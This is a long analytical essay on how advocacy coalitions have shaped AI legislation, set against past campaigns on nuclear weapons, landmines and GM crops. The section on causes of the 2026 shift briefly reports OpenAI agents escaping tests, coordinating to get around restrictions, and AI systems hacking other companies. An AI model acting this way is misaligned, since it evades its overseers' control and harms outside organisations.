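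Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage and suggested that foreign agents were manipulating some of its supporters. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed a non-binding one by 278 to 149, weakened by amendments that allowed the freeze to lapse if arms reductions didn't follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in the autumn. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 states, though mostly for other reasons.

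The movement may have had more influence on Reagan than on the law. Reagan's language softened in 1984, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters much of the credit. Other historians emphasise the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, without whom there would probably have been no agreement.

Of these cases, the nuclear freeze campaign should worry American AI campaigners most. It had the public support, church backing and nationwide organisation that they are trying to build, and it faced a hostile president and a rival power. Members of Congress could endorse a freeze in principle and still vote for the MX missile. They could likewise vote for a resolution declaring that humans must control AI and then oppose binding limits.

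### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners stopped a profitable technology with much smaller protests. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023) draws lessons for AI from that case. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history, surveyed six expert historians, and disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

Genetically modified (GM) crops have genes that scientists have altered directly, often to make the plants resist pests or weedkillers. Few Europeans had heard of them in the 1980s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Environmental groups, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers campaigned against the crops. Harrison found no marches of tens of thousands of people, but a few protesters dressed as superheroes got plenty of media coverage at the offices of Monsanto, the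 leading GM seed company.

Harrison attributes much of the shift to "trigger events", shocking incidents that suddenly draw attention to a problem. In March 1996, just as GM crops began to arrive, Britain was in a crisis over mad cow disease. In February 1997 scientists announced they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved GM food, but they seem to have made people more suspicious of experts and of tampering with nature, and campaigners were ready to take advantage.

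Several governments, some of which included Green parties, banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Campaigners also pressured supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and its major competitors had followed by spring 1999. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but it could not get shops to stock the crops its customers grew.

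In June 1999 five countries announced they would block new approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules. Harrison dates the resulting moratorium from 1999 to 2002, when new rules on releasing GM organisms took effect. Others date it from 1998 to 2004, counting from the last approval before the halt to the first one after it. No parliament passed the moratorium. Each new crop needed approval, so governments could block new crops by refusing to act.

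An approval requirement would reverse the status quo bias that AI campaigners face in Congress, because the companies would be the ones who need a government to act. Campaigners who can't win a ban might therefore do better to seek a rule that companies must get permission before training or release, which would let a few determined officials hold up a dangerous system.

GM farming remained limited in Europe after the moratorium ended. By 2018, according to Harrison, European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. A 2006 World Trade Organization ruling against the EU's approval delays had little effect on farming. But Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and in December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to looser rules for many gene-edited plants.

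The case also shows that a coalition can win on weak evidence. Most scientists consider the GM foods on sale to be as safe as ordinary ones, and the delays may have done more harm than good. Harrison thinks the concerns about AI are better founded, but a lawmaker can't tell that from how broad the coalition is.

### Killer robots and the nuclear ban treaty

Some veterans of the landmine campaign tried the same approach on other weapons. These campaigns are useful to compare because they involved similar people and methods but different weapons.

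The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. Williams helped found it, and Mary Wareham, who had worked with her on landmines, coordinated it for years. The campaign wants a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the same convention that failed to ban mines, where any state can still block agreement. By the end of 2025, the talks had produced 11 non-binding principles but no treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution on the issue and only three voted against, but those three included Russia, which is developing such weapons.

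The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons got a treaty. Austria, Mexico and other sympathetic governments moved the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no country had a veto, and 122 countries adopted the text in 2017. It took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty has not yet required anyone to dismantle a warhead. The NATO members that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection have not joined either. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatize nuclear weapons over time, as the mine ban seemed to do for landmines for a while.

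An AI treaty without the United States and China could easily end up the same way.

### What the successes had in common

Five features come up often as explanations for why some campaigns won. The scores below are rough judgements, and several are open to argument.

| Campaign | Visible victims | Cheap substitutes | Weak or divided industry | Sponsoring government | Clear line to ban | Outcome |
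|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask | Partly | Partly | Yes, divided | Yes, eventually | Yes, an emissions figure | Law |
| Landmines | Yes | Mostly | Yes, weak | Yes | Yes | Treaty, now losing members |
| Nuclear freeze | Partly | Partly, old weapons stayed | No | No | Yes | Non-binding House resolution |
| GM crops | No | Yes, ordinary crops | Partly, shops gave way | Yes | Yes | Moratorium and strict rules |
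| Killer robots | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No treaty by the end of 2025 |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Treaty without nuclear-armed states |
| **Frontier AI** | **Partly** | **Partly** | **Partly, rich but divided** | **No** | **No** | **Undecided** |

Visible victims help a campaign, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. GM campaigners had none, and the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki haven't persuaded any nuclear-armed state to join the ban on nuclear weapons. AI already has victims, such as Megan Garcia's son, but their stories make a stronger case for rules on chatbots than for a limit on superintelligence. A campaign to prevent extinction can't point to victims of it in advance. In 2023 Harrison thought AI hadn't yet had its trigger event. The 2026 hacks by AI agents look more like one, since they were followed by draft bans, parliamentary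 inquiries and a jump in the share of voters who call AI a priority.

AI has better substitutes than its critics suggest. Harrison points out that restricting future training wouldn't take away the systems people already use, just as Europeans who refused GM maize could still buy ordinary maize. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance won't regard existing systems as a substitute.

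Of Harrison's comparisons, the one between the industries is now the most outdated. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison doubted in 2023 that AI companies were spending at that rate. Leading the Future alone now publicly claims more than $140 million, though that money is for elections rather than lobbying and the figure isn't adjusted for inflation. However, the AI industry is more divided than Monsanto and its rivals were, with Anthropic funding groups that want stronger rules.

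AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of supermarkets. Harrison argues that a boycott would achieve little because the laboratories aren't seeking short-term profit and AI has too many uses for people to avoid it. Large customers such as hospitals or government departments might have more influence if they refused to buy from companies without outside safety checks, but that would be a market condition rather than a law.

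The lack of an agreed definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness in proposals to ban it. By contrast, an inspector can check whether a mine explodes when someone steps on it. A computing threshold would be easier to check, much like an emissions limit, but it would become outdated.

A sponsoring government matters most, and the AI campaign is weak on this point. Every campaign in the table that won a binding rule had at least one, though this is partly true by definition, since only governments can pass laws and sign treaties. Whether the sponsors had power over those they wanted to restrict is a more useful distinction. British ministers could control British climate policy, and five EU countries could keep a crop off European fields, but Austria could not disarm Russia. For frontier AI, the sponsors would almost certainly have to include the United States, and neither the US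 nor China has offered to sponsor a ban.

Harrison reached a similar conclusion in 2023, finding that a lack of political allies outweighed all the reasons for optimism about a pause in the short term. Campaigners have many more allies now, but mostly in opposition parties and on the back benches. The Big Ask had the same problem until Cameron, also in opposition, made the government fear being left behind. The American equivalent would be one party's leaders adopting a limit and the other's deciding that opposing it was too politically risky.

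Harrison also recommends alliances with people who have a direct interest in restricting AI, especially artists. This has partly happened, since the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Another suggestion is to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, such as a few executives deciding everyone's future. GM campaigners did this when they called Monsanto "Monsatan". This approach might win over people who are unmoved by a 10% chance of extinction, but it would put off the AI researchers and companies that some campaigners consider allies.

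### Famous campaigns are a biased sample

Campaigns that won, or at least drew crowds large enough to fill Central Park, are better documented than a campaign that collected 40 endorsements and dissolved after two years. The eight campaigns that lgonza compared with ControlAI, for instance, were all relatively successful.

Studying only successful campaigns can make a useless tactic look essential. Suppose 200 campaigns seek a new law and 20 succeed, 16 of them with a broad coalition. Someone who studied only those 20 would see that 80% had a broad coalition and would recommend building one. But if 144 of the 180 failed campaigns also had broad coalitions, the rate is 80% in both groups, and the coalitions made no difference.

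It is hard to tell how much a campaign contributed to an outcome, even in famous cases. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) tried to estimate this for several examples, after two to four hours of research on each. Harrison estimated that protests made Kazakhstan 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to give up its nuclear weapons, which it did in the early 1990s. Such figures are guesses, but they are a reminder that a protest may have contributed little to an event that followed it.

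Friends of the Earth provides a partial remedy, because it tried the Big Ask in many places. Its earlier British campaigns on home energy and road traffic used much the same methods but achieved much less. In 2008 its sister groups in seven European countries began lobbying for climate laws. In Hungary, parliament's environment committee and more than 400 civil society groups, several times as many as in Britain, supported a draft bill. The fossil fuel industry opposed it, and the Socialist government withdrew it shortly before the April 2010 election, which the right-wing party Fidesz won. Carter and Childs blame the financial crisis for much of the difficulty in Europe. They also note that individual legislators were harder to pressure where voters choose between party lists. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden did pass climate laws between 2011 and 2017, but nobody has established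 how much the campaigns contributed.

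## The record on AI legislation

Coalitions have tried to shape AI laws in California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels, with both clear successes and clear failures. In the United States, they have been most successful at stopping Congress from overriding state laws, and fairly successful at winning disclosure and audit requirements. No American bill that would limit which frontier models a company may build or release has become law with that limit intact.

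### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. In its final form it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have set a binding limit by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

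Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted and helped shape it. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on incomes and corporate power. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported it. By the standards of the lobbying research, this was a diverse coalition.

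Wiener weakened the bill that August, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and allowed penalties only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley.

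The coalition persuaded both chambers to pass the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Lobbying by the industry and senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi may have mattered as much as his stated reasons. The legislature could have overridden the veto, but it hasn't overridden one since around 1980.

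### SB 53, the disclosure law that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier AI. Their June 2025 report favoured openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and outside checks. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on similar ideas. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, sponsored this one with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed it.

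Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and refrain from punishing employees who raise serious safety concerns. A company can still release a dangerous model if it has described its procedures honestly and followed them. An earlier version of the bill required yearly independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

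The coalition deserves some credit for returning after a defeat with a bill the governor could accept. But SB 53 also placed a much lighter burden on companies than the defeated bill. Most of the leading laboratories had already promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and the EU was asking for similar documents. Fines under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money in September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

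### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, then in the state assembly. Like SB 1047, it set a binding limit by prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

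Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign, veto or negotiate. Technology companies pressed for changes. In December more than 150 parents, some of them worried about chatbots, asked her to sign the bill as it stood. She signed it later that month, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The amendments removed the rule against deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee the law, which takes effect in January 2027.

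Hochul had a reasonable argument for the changes, since companies find it easier to follow one set of rules than two. President Trump had also just ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and a law resembling California's may have been less vulnerable to a challenge. Supporters won a law but, despite the parents' letter, lost the only part that would have stopped a release.

### Illinois and audits

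Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. It resembles the California and New York laws, but the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

Campaigners had failed to keep audits in California's law the year before, so this was real progress. It probably helped that two large states already required developers to write safety frameworks, because a company that has written one only needs to pay someone to check it. The escape of OpenAI's agents that July is a less likely explanation. Illinois's legislature normally finishes its main session at the end of May, so most of the work on the bill would have been done before the escape.

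| Measure | Strictest proposal | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | No release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The governor vetoed the whole bill | No law |
| SB 53, California | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | Removed before the final vote | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act, New York | No deployment of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Removed in a deal with the governor | Disclosure and faster incident reports |
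| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly outside audits | Kept | Disclosure now, audits from 2028 |

These are only four bills in three states that Democrats control, and their drafters borrowed from one another, so they don't show that a limit could never pass. Legislators voted for one twice, and each time the governor prevented it from taking effect. A campaign that wants a state limit might therefore do better to spend its next year persuading one governor than collecting another hundred endorsements.

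### Civil society and the EU AI Act

European campaigners won some prohibitions. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that November more than 100 organisations, led by digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now, published joint demands for bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and facial recognition in public places, and for a duty to assess how risky systems would affect people's rights.

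The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. It bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with exceptions, and bans building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Police may still use live facial recognition in some cases, and the ban on predictive policing covers only some forms of it. The European Parliament had voted for broader bans, but national governments wanted more freedom for their police. The remaining bans probably survived because of the campaigners' allies in Parliament.

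None of these bans limits how capable a model may be. The rules for general-purpose models came later, mostly because ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating. FLI and others lobbied to include such models, while France, Germany and Italy tried late in 2023 to replace binding rules with a code of conduct. Under the compromise, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations generally have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power could become a binding limit on frontier AI if the Commission used it on a leading model. It is hard to say how much credit campaigners deserve for it, because EU product-safety law commonly gives regulators such powers whether or not anyone campaigns for them.

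### The 99–1 vote

The coalitions' clearest American victory was defensive. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Republican senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban for the Senate, tying it to federal broadband money.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban, as did 17 Republican governors and several hundred state legislators. Unions, children's charities, consumer groups and Steve Bannon also campaigned against it. Musicians worried that it would block a Tennessee law that protects performers from AI copies of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that made exceptions for such laws, but abandoned the deal because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the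 ban.

The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, the ban's supporters knew they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A vote two days earlier on the five-year version might have been close. The governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers, which they would probably have done without any campaign. Still, a cross-partisan coalition gave Republican senators good reason to think they could safely vote against the party's leaders on this.

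The coalition also had a much easier job than one seeking a ban on superintelligence, because its members didn't have to agree on a single rule for AI. A parent defending a chatbot law and a musician defending a voice law both wanted the same vote. Status quo bias also helped them. The coalition won 99 votes, but it can't assume that even half of those senators would vote for a limit on AI.

### Later attempts at pre-emption

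Supporters of pre-emption soon tried again. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in the US House that September, would impose a temporary moratorium on some state laws restricting AI models and systems. House leaders then sought to attach pre-emption to the annual defence authorisation bill. Thirty-six attorneys general objected and conservatives divided again. In December the leaders gave up on using the defence bill but said they would look for another bill to carry the measure.

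Trump acted alone the same month, signing an executive order that created a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws.

Newer proposals offer federal rules in return for pre-emption, which makes them harder to oppose. The contents list of a draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office includes copyright and AI training, the government's own use of AI and, near the end, pre-emption. Blackburn led the fight against pre-emption in 2025, so the draft suggests that she objected to the lack of adequate protections rather than to pre-emption itself. Others who voted with her may think the same.

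Another draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, begins with frontier AI. *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "critical safety incident", "frontier AI framework" and "independent verification organization" among the terms the draft defines. These resemble ideas already in the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress enacted them as a national minimum, people in the other 47 states would gain protection, but if it also barred stricter state laws, no state could add the rule against dangerous releases that New York's legislature passed in 2025.

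By December 2026 Congress had passed neither a general ban on state AI laws nor its own frontier AI law. It had also struggled to legislate on narrower subjects. In June, the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed two such bills as "introduced", one on finding out which copyrighted works companies had used for training and the other on fraudulent online adverts.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

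The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further than any of these. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce the rules.

The sponsors narrowed the definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks. The introduced text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Because matching humans would no longer be enough, the main definition is less likely to cover a product already on sale. The bill keeps a second test, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

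A further ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the systems' ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions, Roll Call reported.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is the EU's threshold for its stricter rules and a tenth of California's. It is more lenient than the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed, which would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a model below this threshold. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

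As with GM crops in Europe, government inaction would then hold companies back. A president who disliked the law would prolong the pause by refusing to staff the department, so an administration that favours fast development seems more likely to staff it quickly with officials who would write weak rules and end the pause.

People who violated the bans could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

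Both sponsors are progressives, but some of their backers work for the companies the sponsors want to restrain. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Like the OpenAI employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance, they may be risking their careers, but their support doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

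The Alliance for Secure AI, which might have brought the bill some conservative support, did not endorse the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, the former Tea Party organiser who runs it, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he thought a "more measured approach" was necessary. Steinhauser is also worried about the danger, and three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal with China to end the race. His response shows how a precise bill can lose the support of people who accept most of the argument for it.

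### Whether the ban covers today's AI

The most specific criticism of the bill came from Del Schlangen, who argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that it would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already developed. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six precursor traits, inside a company or outside it. One trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When they announced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI. They also said that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

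Schlangen also points out that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) and mentions it only once. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Supporters could reply that the bill is meant to cover today's most dangerous models. If current agents already break into other companies' systems, a law that applied only to smarter systems would come too late. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. This position is consistent, but it makes "superintelligence ban" a misleading name, because a voter who tells a pollster that nobody should build superhuman AI hasn't agreed to make this year's models illegal.

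They could also read the trait more narrowly. A model that writes code for a human researcher speeds up part of the work, whereas automating "the process" of research might mean doing all of it. American courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they would give the statute's words more weight than a press release. But "greatly accelerate" has no numerical threshold. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. A company shouldn't have to guess which reading a prosecutor will choose when the penalty may be 20 years.

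The recklessness point is weaker. Criminal law often punishes people who knowingly take an unjustified risk with other people's lives, and it would be reasonable to prosecute an executive who ignored clear test results. The problem is combining that standard with traits so loosely defined that nobody can be sure which systems have them.

Better drafting could address much of the objection. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would already supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so Congress could let companies keep a model while they fix it. Congress could also replace the list of traits with tests that the department sets and updates. These changes would make the bill easier for someone like Steinhauser to support, though they would not satisfy people who oppose a ban in principle.

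### Where the bill stands

The bill is now numbered S. 5493, and the government has published its text as introduced in the Senate. Neither chamber has voted on it. Republicans remain in control until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the bill will almost certainly lapse then.

Casar already seems to be planning for that. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" to stop recursive self-improvement until people had better control of it, which he thought might attract Republican support. He had posted "Ban RSI" online a few days earlier. Khanna has moved in the same direction. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place. Two years earlier he had opposed SB 1047, a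 much milder measure.

A narrower bill would avoid creating a new department and might be easier to explain, but it would still need a workable definition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. So AI is already contributing to its own improvement, and a ban would have to specify how much of the work people must do.

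### What caused the shift in 2026

By the middle of 2026, no member of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. By the end of September, two had introduced one and Khanna was planning a related bill. Sobel had also introduced his in Britain. Campaigners had worked towards this for years, but at least three other things happened at about the same time.

Over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from tests onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and cooperated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their systems had hacked into other companies.

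Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the heads of AI companies then called for more government oversight, and that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Lawmakers have difficulty dismissing a danger as science fiction when the people selling the product describe it.

Warnings also came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and employees endorsed the bill. In late September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report came too late to influence the Sanders–Casar bill, but it undermined the idea that companies could police themselves.

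The timing fits these explanations better than it fits the coalitions' influence. FLI launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration and its adverts in March, but most of the rise in AI's salience came after the summer. Sanders and Casar cited the escaped agents and the companies' broken promises to justify their bill, and did not mention polls, unions or churches. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, so even sympathetic politicians had apparently not thought a ban worth proposing before the hacks.

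But the hacks don't explain all of the legislation. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and the Senate rejected pre-emption that July, a year before OpenAI's agents escaped. The hacks also don't obviously call for a permanent ban on superintelligence. A government that knew only about them might have ordered better security at the laboratories. The executives mostly wanted oversight or a slowdown. The demand for a ban came from campaigners, who had been raising it with politicians since at least October 2025. Most likely, the incidents determined when lawmakers acted, and campaigners had some influence on what the boldest lawmakers proposed.

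The causes also overlap, so assigning the coalitions a percentage of the credit would be guesswork. Coxon was due to speak at FLI's Assembly, which gave an insider's warning a larger audience. The executives were responding partly to the same hacks as everyone else.

The shift did not produce federal legislation either. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. Consensus remained hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) reported that bipartisan talks were under way in the Senate's commerce committee and that OpenAI was the most supportive company. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess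 until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson pledged "steady hands" but did not promise legislation.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to think about such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He described three largely separate "streams". In one, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a crisis. In another, specialists develop proposals, frequently for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and who holds office. A large change becomes possible when the three come together, and Kingdon called that opportunity a policy window.

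Policy windows close quickly because the public loses interest, officials decide they have dealt with the problem, or the people in power change. There is rarely time to develop a policy after a window opens, so people who already have one ready have an advantage.

After a crisis, legislators can pass whichever proposal is ready, even one that fits the crisis badly, as they did with an American drug law in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate the drug industry was close to failure when newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a version of the bill within months. Its best-known provision made companies prove that a drug works before selling it, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous.

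In September 2026, AI campaigners' proposals were unevenly prepared, which was a recognised problem. ControlAI had spent years on its British text, while Sanders and Casar announced their bill three weeks before publishing it, and its loose definitions suggest they were in a hurry. Disclosure and audit laws were much closer to ready because states had already tested the wording. Being ready gives these milder rules an advantage in any crisis, and campaigners who want a limit would need a bill of similar quality before the next crisis.

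The American political stream was the weakest, because the president was hostile and Republican leaders did not want to legislate. It may improve in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, though the president will still be able to veto bills. Some governors have already acted. In September, Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Both may run for president in 2028.

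Kingdon's theory has an obvious weakness, which is that it is easy to say after a law passes that a window was open, and after a bill fails that one of the streams was missing. The theory is more useful as advice to prepare early than as a prediction that the next accident will lead to a limit.

### The White House Accord

The proposal adopted in September 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The signatories promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it carries no legal penalties, so it is not a binding limit.

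The Accord arguably displaced legislation. It let politicians, including Republicans who felt pressure to act, point to a signed document as their response to the hacks. Kingdon thought this was one way policy windows close. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Johnson's promise of steady hands without legislation came on the same day, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) shows him appearing with Trump and the executives.

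The other view is that the Accord is a first draft of a law. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Basu reported that Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* said the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The administration has also begun to add detail. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that by 3 December the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

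Companies agreed in 2023 and 2024 to publish their safety policies, and SB 53 then required the largest ones to do it. Auditors who have worked under the Accord for a year would make a national audit law easier to write and harder for companies to call impractical. But SB 53 turned a promise to disclose into a duty to disclose, which suggests that the Accord would most naturally lead to a law that only requires audits, unless somebody adds a rule that a company must stop when it fails one.

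In the short run, the Accord probably did more to displace legislation than to advance it. But it can't have displaced much, because Congress was very unlikely to pass a limit over Trump's opposition that autumn. Pressure from outside government also continued. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-October a new public campaign, Team Human, was demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

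The greater risk to campaigners is pre-emption. Once the Accord's standards exist, companies can offer them to Congress as a ready-made national rule and ask it to override state laws in exchange. The ban on state laws that the coalition defeated by 99 votes to 1 offered no national standards in return. This time the coalition would have to oppose a bill that requires real audits, and some of its members would probably prefer to accept it.
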